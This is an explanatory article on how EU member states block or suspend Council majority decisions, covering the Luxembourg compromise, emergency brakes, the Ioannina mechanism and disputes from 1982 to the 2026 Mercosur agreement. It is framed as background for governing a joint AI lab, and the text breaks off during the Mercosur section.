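# Emergency brakes, the Luxembourg compromise and the Ioannina mechanism: how EU members suspend majority decisions, and what that suggests for a joint AI lab

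## How the EU Council votes and how a minority can stop it

The European Union (EU) has 27 member states, and its common institutions can make law that binds all of them. About 80% of this legislation passes by a weighted majority, called a "qualified majority", according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, an official guide last reviewed in February 2026. A government can therefore vote against a law, lose, and have to apply it anyway. Since 1966 the member states have created several devices that let one state, or a few, stop or slow a decision they would otherwise lose. Some of these devices are treaty articles, while others are political statements or habits with no legal force.

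A joint AI lab is a proposed project in which several governments would together own or oversee the development of the most advanced AI. Its designers might study the EU's devices for suspending majority decisions because the lab's members would face a similar choice between letting one government paralyse the lab and letting a majority override a government that wants to stop.

### Who proposes and who decides

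The basic rules are in two treaties. The Treaty on European Union lists seven institutions under the heading *Provisions on the Institutions*, and four of them matter here. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the procedures in more detail.

The European Commission is the EU's executive. Its members serve for five years and may not take instructions from any government. With some exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Citizens directly elect the members of the European Parliament, also for five years. The Council consists of one minister from each member state, who can commit that state's government and casts its vote. Parliament and the Council adopt laws jointly.

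The European Council is a separate institution from the Council, made up of the heads of state or government, its own President and the President of the Commission. It sets the EU's general political direction and has no formal legislative functions (Mácsai and Pradier, 2025, *Council of the European Union*). Its members decide by consensus unless the treaties provide otherwise. This rule matters here because several of the devices move a dispute from the Council, where a minister can be outvoted, to the European Council, where a head of government usually cannot be.

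Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure, set out in Article 294 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*. The Commission sends its proposal to Parliament and the Council, and Parliament adopts a position. If the Council approves that position, the law passes at first reading. If not, the Council adopts its own position and sends it to Parliament, which has three months to accept, reject or amend it. If Parliament takes no decision in that time, it is treated as having accepted. If a majority of all Parliament's members reject the Council's position, the proposal fails. If Parliament proposes amendments, the Council has three months to approve them all. Otherwise, a Conciliation Committee with equal numbers from the two institutions has six weeks to agree on a joint text, which Parliament and the Council then have six more weeks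 to adopt.

The outcome is usually a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, or a directive, which requires the states to achieve a result but lets them choose how.

Until the conciliation stage, the Council can amend a Commission proposal without the Commission's agreement only by a unanimous vote. A majority of ministers who want a different text therefore need the Commission to change it, which it may do at any time before the Council has acted. This lets the Commission act as a broker when opposition builds. It can soften the proposal enough to win over one or two opponents, or leave it unchanged and see whether they have enough votes to block it.

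Article 294 sets time limits for the second reading and everything after it, but none for the first, so a proposal with too little support in the Council can stay pending indefinitely without being voted down. The state that holds the Council's rotating presidency normally decides whether to call a vote. Another minister or the Commission may ask for one, but a majority of the ministers must agree to hold it, according to the Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?* The member states' permanent representatives, who prepare the ministers' meetings in a committee known as Coreper, cannot vote on legal acts, but they can indicate how their ministers intend to vote, which helps the presidency judge whether it has a majority.

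Ministers take most Council decisions without a formal vote, according to *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*, published by the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS). The voting rules still matter in these cases, because everyone in the room can work out whether a proposal would win a vote.

### The arithmetic of a qualified majority

A qualified majority requires votes in favour from at least 55% of the member states, or 15 of the 27, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council updates the population figures every January. For 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives a total of 452,162,974 people, which puts the 65% threshold at 293,905,933.

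Opponents can defeat a proposal by preventing either condition from being met. Thirteen states can do it whatever their size, since only 14 then remain in favour. A smaller group can do it if its members have more than 35% of the EU's population, but the treaty requires a blocking minority to include at least four states. If only three or fewer states oppose the proposal, it passes regardless of their population.

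Suppose that Germany, France and Italy oppose a proposal and the other 24 states support it. Germany has 18.47% of the EU's population, France 15.18% and Italy 13.19%, or 46.84% together. The supporters have 53.16%, which is about 53.5 million people short of the population threshold. The proposal still passes, because a blocking minority needs at least four states. If Malta, with 0.13% of the population, joins the opponents, the supporters' share falls only to about 53.04%, but four states now oppose the proposal, so the population threshold applies and the proposal fails. Malta could also block it by abstaining, because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against under qualified majority voting.

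The four-state minimum keeps the largest members from blocking a proposal on their own, but they need only one more ally, of any size. It changes the result only for groups of exactly three, since no two states together have 35% of the EU's population (Germany and France come closest, with about 33.65%). The 13 smallest states, by contrast, could block a proposal with about 9.6% of the population on the 2026 figures.

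A higher threshold applies when a proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the High Representative, who conducts the EU's foreign policy. At least 72% of the states, or 20 of the 27, must then support it, so eight states can block it. The 65% population condition stays the same. When only some states take part in a policy, as with the euro, only those states vote, and the Council calculates the percentages among them.

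The Council must be unanimous on some subjects. The Council of the European Union's *Unanimity* lists, among others, most of foreign policy, the admission of new members, the harmonisation of indirect taxes and the EU's long-term budget. One vote against defeats a proposal in these fields. An abstention does not, although it helps to block a measure that needs a qualified majority.

### What a block leaves in place

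If the last stage of the legislative procedure fails, then under the treaty the proposed act "shall be deemed not to have been adopted". Any earlier EU law on the subject stays in force, and where there is none, national laws continue to apply. A state that blocks a proposal therefore gains only the status quo, meaning the law as it already stands.

How much a state gains by blocking depends on what it wants. Blocking fully satisfies a government that is content with the present law, but one that wants a different reform gains nothing directly and has to hope that the others want their own version enough to make concessions for its consent. Delay also helps a government that prefers the present law, because a four-month suspension keeps that law in force four months longer.

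Once the Council and Parliament have adopted a law, the advantage passes to the states that support it. Repealing it normally requires another law, which again needs a Commission proposal and a qualified majority, and the supporters may now have a blocking minority of their own. A state that wants to stop a law therefore has to do so before adoption. But if a measure expires unless a new decision renews it, a state can end it by blocking the renewal.

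### Four kinds of blocking power

Depending on the device, states can defeat a decision, suspend the procedure, force more discussion, or stand aside while others proceed.

Any member state can defeat a proposal that requires unanimity, while a large enough coalition can defeat one that requires a qualified majority. The "Luxembourg veto" informally lets a single state block a qualified majority decision as well. The state claims that a vital national interest is at stake, and enough of the others decline to outvote it. No treaty article obliges them to hold back, so the veto depends on their willingness to do so.

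Article 31 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* contains a similar written device for foreign policy, the national policy brake. Ministers take some foreign policy decisions by qualified majority, and a state can prevent such a vote by declaring that it opposes the decision "for vital and stated reasons of national policy". The High Representative then looks for a solution that the state can accept. If that fails, the Council may, by a qualified majority, ask for the matter to go to the European Council, which must decide unanimously, so the objector can still block the decision there.

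An emergency brake lets a single government halt a draft law by declaring that it would affect important or fundamental aspects of its national system. The dispute then goes to the European Council for up to four months. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) contains one brake on social security law for people who move between member states for work (Article 48) and others on criminal law (Articles 82 and 83). On paper, a brake is weaker than a veto, because the heads of government can send the draft back for a vote. But they need a consensus to do that with a criminal law directive, and a social security proposal falls if they take no action, so a suspension can end in the proposal's defeat.

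The Ioannina mechanism gives states that come close to a blocking minority an even weaker power: they can force more discussion. Its current text, in the *Declarations annexed to the Final Act of the Intergovernmental Conference* (2007), obliges the Council to discuss the issue and do all in its power to find a satisfactory solution "within a reasonable time". The text does not take away the majority's right to vote in the end.

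The Luxembourg compromise of 1966 also commits governments only to discussion, at least in the part that all six member states at the time accepted. Where very important interests were at stake, ministers would "endeavour, within a reasonable period" to find solutions that all of them could adopt, according to the text published by CVCE, a digital archive on European integration. France added its view that the discussion must then continue until everyone agreed, and the six governments recorded that they differed on this point. In June 1982 the British minister Malcolm Rifkind told Parliament that the compromise "is not a legal document" (Hansard 1982). The text and the Luxembourg veto that grew out of it therefore confer different powers, although politicians often use one name for both.

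Two further devices let a state stand aside. Constructive abstention, also used in foreign policy, allows a government to abstain with a formal declaration. The government then has no duty to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU and must not obstruct it. Enhanced cooperation, under Article 20 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, allows at least nine member states, as a last resort, to adopt measures that bind only themselves. An objecting state outside the group is not bound by these measures but can no longer prevent them. This may be enough for a government that only objects to applying a measure at home, but it is of little use to one that fears the effects of its neighbours adopting it.

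The brake that the United Kingdom negotiated in 2016 would have let a member state, with the Council's permission, restrict in-work benefits for workers newly arrived from elsewhere in the EU. It is harder to classify than the other brakes, which act on a proposal, because it would have limited an entitlement under existing law. It comes closest to a power of suspension. It never took effect, because British voters chose in June 2016 to leave the EU.

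## The Luxembourg compromise of 1966 and two decades of near-unanimity

The Luxembourg compromise, the oldest of these devices, came out of a dispute over farm subsidies. In 1965 the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU, had six members: France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Its founding treaty, the Treaty of Rome, gave them twelve years from 1958 to build a common market, in three four-year stages. The third stage began on 1 January 1966, and from that day the Council could decide by majority on matters such as grain prices, trade agreements and movements of capital.

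According to CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, a qualified majority then required 12 of 17 weighted votes, with four each for France, West Germany and Italy, two each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and one for Luxembourg. France could be outvoted if it stood alone, because the other five members had 13 votes. Luxembourg's support would not have changed that, since the remaining four still had 12, but France and any other member could have blocked a proposal together.

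### The empty chair

*Spanning the River*, van Middelaar's (2008) history of the crisis, describes three linked proposals that the Commission adopted in March 1965. A European fund would gradually take over all payments to farmers. Import duties would go straight into the Community's budget instead of to national treasuries. The European Parliament, then an assembly of national parliamentarians, would gain real influence over how the money was spent. France wanted the first proposal and rejected the other two. It was also annoyed that the Commission's president, Walter Hallstein, had presented the plans to the Parliament before the governments received them.

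The existing arrangement for farm finance expired at the end of June, and the ministers met from 28 to 30 June to replace it. Maurice Couve de Murville, the French foreign minister, was in the chair and wanted to settle farm finance alone. The Italian, West German and Dutch ministers insisted on discussing all three proposals. Their parliaments were pressing them to, and none of them wanted to agree to France's request without getting something in return. At two in the morning on 1 July Couve announced that a serious crisis had broken out. Within a week President Charles de Gaulle had recalled France's representatives, and no French minister sat in the Council again until January. This boycott became known as the "empty chair crisis".

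Van Middelaar thinks de Gaulle was looking for a rupture and that his real aim was to prevent majority voting. The evidence is fairly strong: de Gaulle privately called the quarrel over farm finance an unexpected pretext, and Couve said many years later that he had gone back to Brussels with the president's blessing and "burnt the bridges". Farm finance and majority voting were connected in any case. In September de Gaulle argued publicly that a majority could at any time take away what France had won for its farmers.

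The other governments, soon known as the Five, went on meeting as the Council. They took only minor decisions, which France approved in writing. When Couve called in October for a comprehensive revision of the treaty, the Five signed a secret declaration that the treaty would not change, and showed it to the French. They also made a considerable concession by inviting France to a Council meeting without the Commission.

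French voters then weakened de Gaulle's position. The largest farmers' federation feared for its members' subsidies and urged them to vote against him in the presidential election that December. He had expected to win outright in the first round but took only 44%, and won only in the second. Between the two rounds he signalled that France would accept the invitation.

### What the six governments agreed

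The ministers met in Luxembourg on 17–18 and 28–29 January 1966. Couve did not press for an amendment to the treaty, according to the EEC Council's *Final Communiqué of the extraordinary session of the Council* (1966). He proposed a political agreement that the Council would not hold a majority vote whenever a member asked it not to because the question was vital to that country. The others were willing to promise to keep trying to reach unanimity, but they wanted to be able to vote in the end. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, suggested limiting negotiations to three rounds. Couve refused, according to van Middelaar.

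The statement on voting has four clauses. In the first, the members jointly promise to seek, within a reasonable time, solutions that all the ministers can adopt. The promise applies only where the treaty allows a majority decision on a Commission proposal and "very important interests of one or more partners are at stake". The solutions must respect the Community's interests as well as the members' own. The clause does not provide for what happens if the ministers fail to agree.

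The second clause adds France's view that discussion must then continue until everyone agrees. If the Five had accepted this view, any government with a very important interest at stake could have blocked a decision by continuing to disagree. The third clause records the disagreement, and the fourth says that it does not stop the Community from resuming work under its normal procedure. Die Welt's *Compromise in Luxembourg* (1966), dated 31 January, reported that the conference had reached no agreement on the main point at issue.

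The ministers went further on farming, agreeing to take a list of decisions by common consent. These included the regulation on farm finance, the organisation of the sugar market, and common prices for milk, beef, rice and olive oil. According to a note reprinted in Hansard (1974), all of these questions had been under discussion before 1 July 1965. France thus obtained a plain promise of unanimity, but only for a fixed list of farm questions that were then open.

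The general statement left much more undefined. It set no test for a "very important" interest, and CVCE notes that this left the judgment to the state making the claim, with no arbitration if others disputed it. A "reasonable time" could mean weeks or years. Van Middelaar defends the omissions, arguing that fixed criteria would have prevented the political bargaining the statement was meant to allow. But a government with a minor objection could plead a very important interest as easily as one with a grave objection, and the others had no agreed standard for rejecting the claim.

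### A text without legal force

Pierre Werner, the prime minister of Luxembourg, chaired the talks and told journalists that the statements were "declarations of intent of a political nature". The British government took much the same view after it joined. Its minister Roy Hattersley told Parliament in June 1974 that the compromise was a "practical understanding", not a treaty or a formal international agreement, and that it did not formally modify any treaty article. Neither the Commission nor the European Court of Justice ever recognised it, according to the entry *Luxembourg compromise* in the reference dictionary of Eurofound, an EU agency. On this view, majority votes remained lawful throughout, and a state that lost one had to apply the result.

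According to the Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory's *The legacy of the Luxembourg Compromise, 1966–1986*, there is still debate over whether the compromise was a political arrangement, international law, Community law or custom. Van Middelaar argues that its status changed with use. When France first pleaded a vital interest against a majority, the others gave way, and he thinks this precedent turned an announced veto into a "constitutional convention", a rule that rests on practice. British and French politicians maintained into the 1990s that the compromise was still in effect because nobody had revoked it. Some Community lawyers called it a myth because it conflicted with the treaty.

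Reestman and Beukers (2017) argue in *Not dead yet* that the Luxembourg veto was never a right, because it always depended on other governments accepting it. This seems the most accurate description, and it explains why a text with no legal force could still matter. Robert Marjolin, a French member of the Commission during the crisis, later asked what the Five could have done if they had outvoted France and France had refused to apply the decision. He wrote that going to the Court of Justice was "conceivable, but absurd", because the Community would have blown up.

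### How the habit spread

The Five also had reasons to avoid votes. Each government knew it might be in the minority next time, and none of them thought the Council had to vote on everything just because the treaty allowed it. They also had to enforce Community decisions at home. Couve once asked a French parliamentarian whether the Commission or the member states would face the revolt of German farmers if the Council set grain prices against Germany's will. The Five had agreed among themselves not to invoke the statement, but van Middelaar reports that they soon used it too.

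Governments rarely invoked the compromise formally, perhaps ten times in fifteen years, but it had a wider effect on routine business. The Council took almost all its decisions unanimously, even when no state claimed a very important interest, and CVCE describes governments blocking decisions over issues that were sometimes minor. A minister had little need to claim such an interest if the chair was not going to call a vote. The Belgian diplomat Jean De Ruyt, whose figures van Middelaar cites, counted between six and ten votes in the Council from 1966 to 1974, about 35 from 1975 to 1979 and about 90 from 1980 to 1984.

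Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973 and adopted the habit of seeking unanimity. The British government understood the veto to be part of how the Community worked. At the end of the decade, three senior figures known as the "three wise men" consulted all nine governments about the Community's institutions and found none in favour of a majority vote when another state's very important interests were at stake.

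By 1974, many governments thought that unanimity had spread too far. In February, the Irish foreign minister, Garret FitzGerald, told the Council that it could avoid abuse of the unanimity principle where no one's vital interests were at stake. In December, the nine heads of government met in Paris. In the European Communities' *Final communiqué of the Paris Summit (9 and 10 December 1974)* (1974), they declared it necessary to "renounce the practice" of making agreement on all questions conditional on unanimous consent. They also promised their permanent representatives in Brussels more latitude, so that ministers would need to discuss only the most important political problems.

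The heads of government renounced only the practice of requiring unanimity "on all questions", whatever their respective positions on the 1966 text, so the communiqué left open the old disagreement about very important interests. The wording was a compromise. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, found in the archives that Britain wanted an explicit reference to the Luxembourg compromise or to vital interests, and that West Germany would accept neither. Prime Minister Harold Wilson then told the British Parliament that the summit had agreed no change in the practice. He had domestic reasons to play down the communiqué, since his party was divided over membership and a referendum was approaching.

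### Did the compromise paralyse the Community?

According to the usual account, the Luxembourg compromise kept majority voting rare for two decades. Anthony Teasdale wrote in 1993 that hundreds of Commission proposals were stillborn even though states seldom invoked the compromise, and that the Paris communiqué "changed nothing". Andrew Moravcsik, in his 1998 history of European integration, argued that voting as the treaty intended returned only with the Single European Act, a treaty reform that took effect in 1987 and greatly extended majority voting.

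Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999) tested this account statistically. If ministers always waited for unanimity, the treaty's voting rule should not have affected how long a proposal took. If they believed a vote was possible, opponents should have settled sooner under majority rule, even if nobody called a vote. Counting votes cannot distinguish these cases, because a credible threat of a vote may make holding one unnecessary.

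Golub collected 1,262 directives that the Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995. He left out regulations, many of which were routine annual adjustments. By the end of 1996 the Council had adopted 1,006 of the proposals, the Commission had withdrawn 121 and 135 were still pending. To compare how long the proposals took, he used event history analysis, which counts a proposal still pending after five years as having lasted at least five years. Ordinary regression would drop that proposal or understate its duration. He controlled for the Parliament's role, the accession of new members, the backlog of proposals and the Community's move into new policy fields.

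For 1974 to 1979 his model gives majority voting a coefficient of −1.36, which means that it cut the duration of a proposal by about 74% ((e^−1.36 − 1) × 100). A proposal that would have taken 100 weeks under unanimity took about 26 under majority voting. The Council was also getting faster in these supposedly stagnant years. The median directive proposed in 1974 took 1,177 days, compared with 236 days for the median directive proposed in 1978.

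The slowdown came later, between 1979 and 1983, and Golub attributes it to Margaret Thatcher's arrival as British prime minister and her campaign over the Community budget. That part of his argument is weaker because his "Thatcher" variable marks every proposal made from 1979 onwards, so it would also capture the effect of anything else that changed around that time.

His findings for 1987 are stronger evidence against the usual account. The typical waiting time of newly adopted directives was at its lowest that year. If the veto habit had been holding up a mass of old proposals, the Single European Act should have released them, and many of the directives adopted in 1987 should have been long delayed. Many old proposals had instead passed in 1982, without any change in the voting rules.

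An obvious objection to the 74% figure is that the treaty's drafters presumably kept unanimity for sensitive subjects, so majority proposals might have moved faster even in a Council that never voted. Golub considers a version of this objection, that only trivial matters came under majority rule. He replies that an earlier study had ranked many proposals from 1958 to 1981 as very important or fundamental, and that the Council had adopted directives on banking, diplomas and vehicle standards within about a year. However, some of his examples came under unanimity, so they do not fully answer the objection.

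His results for the years after 1979, when the advantage of majority voting shrank from 74% to 13%, may offer a better answer. The treaty rules had not changed, and differences in subject matter alone would not easily explain so sharp a fall. The rule seems to have had much less effect when governments did not expect the others to use it.

Golub and Ovádek returned to the question with 1,616 proposals from 1973 to 1976, this time including regulations and decisions as well as directives, and followed them until January 1981. They reasoned that if the compromise had disabled majority voting and the Paris summit of December 1974 had restored it, then after the summit the Commission would propose more measures under majority rule, the Council would accept that choice more often, and majority proposals would pass faster.

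None of this happened. The number and share of majority proposals both fell, and the summit made no significant difference to how much majority voting sped up adoption, which was already a substantial amount. Before the summit, a pending directive was about five times as likely to pass at any given moment under majority rule as under unanimity. The rate was 43% higher for regulations and 58% higher for decisions, though the estimate for decisions is less certain. Golub and Ovádek conclude that there was little for the summit to restore. They add that about 70% of all proposals came under majority rule, which contradicts Moravcsik's explanation that the communiqué had no effect because nearly all decisions legally required unanimity.

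Some of their own evidence fits this conclusion less well. They traced 28 proposals on farm tariffs, which the Commission could base on either a treaty article on agriculture, which allowed a majority vote, or one on customs duties, which almost always required unanimity. The Council switched 10 of the 11 proposals based on the majority article to the unanimity article before the summit, and 9 of 10 afterwards.

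In one of these cases, from 1975, Ireland alone opposed lower duties on several kinds of fish, and a Commission official reported that the prospect of a vote had "served to expedite agreement". Yet the Council adopted the measure under the unanimity article, with a duty of 15% on mackerel instead of the proposed 12%, and 12% on herring instead of 8%. The Netherlands preferred the majority article but gave way to get agreement quickly. Ministers could evidently avoid majority rule without anyone claiming a vital interest, at least where the treaty offered them a choice of article.

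These studies contradict the claim of general paralysis, at least for the years from 1973. The Commission's own count before the Paris summit is further evidence against it, as it found only five majority proposals that vetoes were improperly holding up. The compromise's effect from 1966 to 1972 is less clear because neither study tested those years, but Golub and Ovádek cite separate research by Ovádek that found no obvious lasting fall in the rate of adoption after the boycott.

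A weaker version of the usual account remains plausible. In the 1970s, governments and the Commission believed that states were abusing the veto, and Golub and Ovádek admit that they cannot explain the gap between this belief and their results. One possible explanation is that the Commission adapted to the veto, which CVCE describes as a practical limit on the Commission's right to propose legislation. If officials dropped or softened ideas that one government was sure to resist, the proposals that reached the Council would have moved at a reasonable pace, and data on their speed would not include the proposals that officials never sent.

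## When states pleaded a vital interest, from farm prices in 1982 to Mercosur in 2026

Nobody has a complete list of the times a government pleaded a vital interest to stop a vote, although members of the British Parliament repeatedly asked for one. In June 1975 Roy Hattersley replied that the question of formal vetoes "has not arisen", because the Council kept talking until it reached a consensus, according to Hansard (1975), the record of parliamentary debates. Douglas Hurd, then a Foreign Office minister, conceded that the Council had put off many decisions since 1979 because one or more states objected, but he could not separate formal uses of the compromise from tacit ones (Hansard, 1982). In February 1999 the government said that neither it nor the Council's secretariat kept formal records (Hansard, 1999).

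In both 1986 and 1999, British ministers gave the same two dates on which Britain had invoked the Luxembourg compromise. The first was 25 July 1978, when the Council was about to conclude fisheries agreements with Sweden and the Faroe Islands. The British minister said he could not accept a majority decision because the agreements affected a fundamental national interest. According to a later answer in Hansard (1999), the German presidency then did not push the matter to a vote, so Britain did not need other governments to declare their support. The second date was 18 May 1982, when the chair did call a vote.

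The usual count of perhaps ten invocations in 15 years comes from Teasdale. It covers only formal invocations, by any member state, so it omits tacit cases, and it stops before the two best-documented disputes. CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise* says states invoked the compromise "frequently", probably because it uses a looser definition. De Ruyt's totals show how often the Council voted, so they don't measure how often a state prevented a vote. The totals are also doubtful. Golub and Ovádek point out that De Ruyt joined Coreper only in 1982 and that other insiders disagreed with one another. The Commission reported that majority voting had become "standard practice" by 1977, while a former head of the Council's legal service remembered only about ten votes in 1980.

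None of these figures can give a success rate for the veto. The disputes of 1982 and 1985 are more useful because we know which governments refused to vote.

### Britain loses the vote on farm prices, May 1982

Every year the Community's agriculture ministers fixed guaranteed prices for farm products. Britain had earlier agreed to the 1982 prices, but decided to hold them up until it won a satisfactory reduction in its net contribution to the Community budget. On 18 May its minister asked the Council to defer the vote. The Belgian chair went ahead with it, and only Denmark and Greece sided with Britain.

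The 1982 farm prices passed with exactly the 45 votes that a Commission proposal needed, out of 63 held by the ten member states. Britain, with ten votes, Greece, with five, and Denmark, with three, declined to vote. If any of the other seven states had also declined, even Luxembourg with its two votes, the prices would have failed.

France and Ireland normally defended the veto, but they refused to help Britain because its complaint concerned the budget and not the proposed farm prices. Edith Cresson, the French agriculture minister, said afterwards that her government had not abandoned the compromise, but that its purpose could not be to let one state "paralyse the functioning of the Community". The other governments had improvised a requirement, absent from the 1966 text, that a vital interest concern the decision being voted on. That requirement suited France, whose farmers were waiting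 for the higher prices.

The British government rejected this reasoning three days later, insisting that a rule could not benefit some members of the Community and not others (Hansard, 1982). One peer doubted whether this was a proper use of the veto, since Britain's partners did not believe that a percentage point or so on farm prices was vital to it (Hansard, 1982).

Britain nevertheless applied the decision. A British paper of June 1982, published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, accepts that the Council had lawfully adopted the prices, since the compromise was "only a convention". The government instead tried to get a right of veto written into a new European agreement that Germany and Italy were promoting. When the members signed a Solemn Declaration in 1983, van Middelaar writes, France, Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Greece still supported the veto, while the other five founding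 members wanted to abolish it.

### Germany joins the club, June 1985

West Germany was therefore an unlikely state to use the veto next. In spring 1985 the Commission wanted to cut cereal prices by 3.6%, and negotiations had already halved the cut to 1.8%. At a meeting from 13 to 16 May, the German agriculture minister, Ignaz Kiechle, rejected even that. Using the words of the compromise, he said that very important interests were at stake and that Germany would not agree to a vote. The ministers settled the prices of everything except cereals and rapeseed. The British minister, Michael Jopling, told the Commons that "the West Germans have now joined the club" (Hansard, 1985).

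The ministers met again on 11 and 12 June, and Jopling's statement in Hansard (1985) gives an unusually full account. The Commission submitted ten draft regulations, including the 1.8% cut. When the Italian presidency announced a vote, Kiechle formally invoked the second paragraph of the compromise, which contains the French view. Jopling replied that he objected to a vote and would neither vote nor abstain. The ministers of Denmark, France, Greece and Ireland made similar statements. The presidency held the vote anyway, but Germany and its five supporters refused to take part. The regulations failed because the four remaining states (Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg) had only 22 of the 45 votes required.

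Germany could not have blocked the measure alone, because the others would still have had 53 votes without its ten. Its five supporters withheld another 31. At least one of them, Britain, wanted the measure to pass, and Jopling regretted the loss of "sensible price arrangements" that he had helped to block. He backed Germany for the sake of reciprocity. In May, a backbencher had asked whether Germany could now exercise a veto and Britain could not, and Jopling had answered that the German move considerably strengthened Britain's hand.

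According to Der Spiegel's *The moment of truth* (1985), both supporters and opponents of the veto wanted the vote. The British hoped to show the Germans how essential the veto was, while opponents hoped to make Bonn accept a majority decision for once. German officials blamed Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, for forcing the issue.

Germany's victory also achieved less than it seemed to, because Kiechle's supporters could stop the Council from acting but not the Commission. A state that blocks a new law normally keeps the old one, but farm prices ran for a single season, and the new season for rapeseed and durum wheat began on 1 July, so somebody had to manage the markets without a Council decision. The headline of the European Commission's *Conseil "Agriculture"* (1985) shows that by 14 June the Commission intended to fill the gap itself. Ten days later Der Spiegel reported that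 the Commission had used every legal instrument it had and disregarded the German veto.

The episode embarrassed Chancellor Helmut Kohl, who had hoped to abolish the veto with President François Mitterrand at a summit in Milan later that month. Kohl argued that his using it showed how badly it obstructed decisions. Geoffrey Howe, the British foreign secretary, had instead concluded in May that Germany had confirmed no state was ready to be voted down on an important national interest (Hansard, 1985). Howe did want to make the plea harder to make. He described a proposal under which a state asking for talks to continue until everyone agreed would have had to explain itself "fully and formally" to the foreign ministers (Hansard, 1985).

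The governments chose a different reform. The Milan summit led to the Single European Act, and in July 1987 the Council also changed its rules of procedure so that the chair had to call a vote if a majority of ministers asked for one. Until then, the chair had called votes on its own initiative. After the change, a sympathetic presidency could no longer protect an objector by itself, as Germany's had protected Britain in 1978.

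### Disputes after 1987

Governments became more cautious. In 1992 and 1993 Britain considered pleading a vital interest against two social policy directives, on parental leave and working hours, but feared this would backfire and went to the Court of Justice instead. In 1993 France publicly threatened to block a European statement in trade negotiations with the United States. Van Middelaar thinks that by this time both governments expected an actual veto to damage more of their interests than it would protect.

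Britain's best-known obstruction of the 1990s relied on the treaty's unanimity rules rather than the Luxembourg compromise. In March 1996 the EU banned exports of British beef, after British ministers announced a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal brain disease in people. On 21 May the prime minister, John Major, said Britain would block decisions that required unanimity, whatever their subject, until the other members agreed on a way to lift the ban. He ended the policy a month later at a summit in Florence, in return for a step-by-step plan with no dates. As in 1982, Britain was holding up one matter to win another, but this time its partners could not dismiss the tactic as a misuse and vote anyway, because the treaty required British consent. Smaller states have used the same method. In 2007 Bulgaria threatened not to sign an agreement with Montenegro until the European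 Central Bank accepted the Cyrillic spelling of "euro", and it got its way.

Reestman and Beukers cite three later disputes as evidence that the Luxembourg veto survived. In 1999 Britain blocked a directive that would have given artists a share of the price whenever their works were resold, but only until 2001, when the EU adopted a directive on resale rights. Also in 1999, France and Britain supported Spain in opposing a directive on air safety. The third example, Poland's strong opposition to a reform of the sugar market in 2005, is the weakest because ministers agreed that November to cut the guaranteed price by 36%.

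The clearest recent test came in June 2014, when David Cameron, the British prime minister, opposed the nomination of Jean-Claude Juncker as Commission president, which the European Council can decide by qualified majority. When he saw he would lose, he sounded out other leaders on whether pleading a vital interest would work. President François Hollande publicly accepted that France had inherited a veto from the compromise, but said it was for choices that determine a country's future, and that this was only a discussion about the next Commission president. France had taken the same position in 1982, when it supported the veto in principle but did not accept its use in that case. The leaders nominated Juncker, with only Britain and Hungary against.

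### Is the veto dead?

Teasdale's 1993 article *The Life and Death of the Luxembourg Compromise* treats the compromise as having ended when governments accepted majority voting after the Single European Act. Van Middelaar broadly agrees, although he notes that politicians kept telling voters otherwise. Howe assured the Commons in 1986 that the compromise remained "untouched and unaffected". In van Middelaar's view, the ideas behind the veto, that national interests deserve a hearing and that a minority may need more time, survived in the treaty's foreign policy brake, the Ioannina mechanism and the meetings of heads of government.

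The German jurist Rudolf Streinz reached a similar conclusion in the 2016 edition of his textbook on European law. He regards the compromise as obsolete because the treaties now contain emergency brakes and the Lisbon Treaty carries a declaration on the Ioannina mechanism. But these devices do not replace the compromise in most of the fields where governments had used it. The emergency brakes he lists cover social security and criminal law, and the Ioannina mechanism only prolongs discussion. Neither would have given Britain a veto over farm prices or Juncker, or Germany one over cereals.

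Reestman and Beukers think the veto survives because it never needed everyone's consent. They describe it as an informal promise among a few states, historically France, Britain, Denmark, Ireland, Spain and Greece, to support one another when one of them pleads a vital interest. If these states have enough votes to block a decision, the veto works even if the other members object to it. The promise was never formal, so no one has abolished it. Reestman and Beukers concede that the veto is rarely used, but they also argue that the EU cannot risk overriding a government that will not carry out the decision, and they see the 2015 vote on relocating refugees as proof.

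The most surprising support for the Luxembourg compromise comes from the German Federal Constitutional Court. In its final *Gauweiler* decision of 21 June 2016, on the European Central Bank's plan to buy government bonds, the court considered what Germany's government and parliament must do when an EU body is about to exceed its powers or encroach on Germany's constitutional identity. It held that the government should use its vote, any veto rights and an appeal to the Luxembourg compromise. The judges cited a 1984 book by Streinz, though he now thinks the compromise obsolete. Another German law professor, Matthias Ruffert, called it a "eurosceptic fossil" and said the judges should have left it for their coffee break.

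The decision has limited practical effect. A German court can require the German government to invoke the compromise, but it cannot make Spain or Denmark refuse to vote. In 1982 and 1985, the outcome depended on how the other governments responded.

Much of this disagreement is about what "veto" means. The general expectation in the 1970s that the Council would not outvote a state on a vital interest has gone. A willingness among some governments to help each other block proposals is much harder to disprove, because it becomes visible only when one of them asks for help. Britain's departure has certainly weakened it. The group's five remaining members have only about 31% of the EU's population, short of the 35% needed to block a proposal, so they would need an ally from outside the group.

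### France and the Mercosur agreement

The EU's trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc founded by Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, looked like an ideal case for pleading a vital interest. France objected over farming, all the major French parties opposed the deal, and French farmers were blocking roads in protest.

France had no legal veto over the Mercosur agreement because the Commission had put the trade provisions into a separate interim agreement, which needed only a qualified majority in the Council and the European Parliament's approval. The French Senate described this split as a way of escaping the unanimity rule. From December 2024 France and several other governments tried to form a blocking minority.

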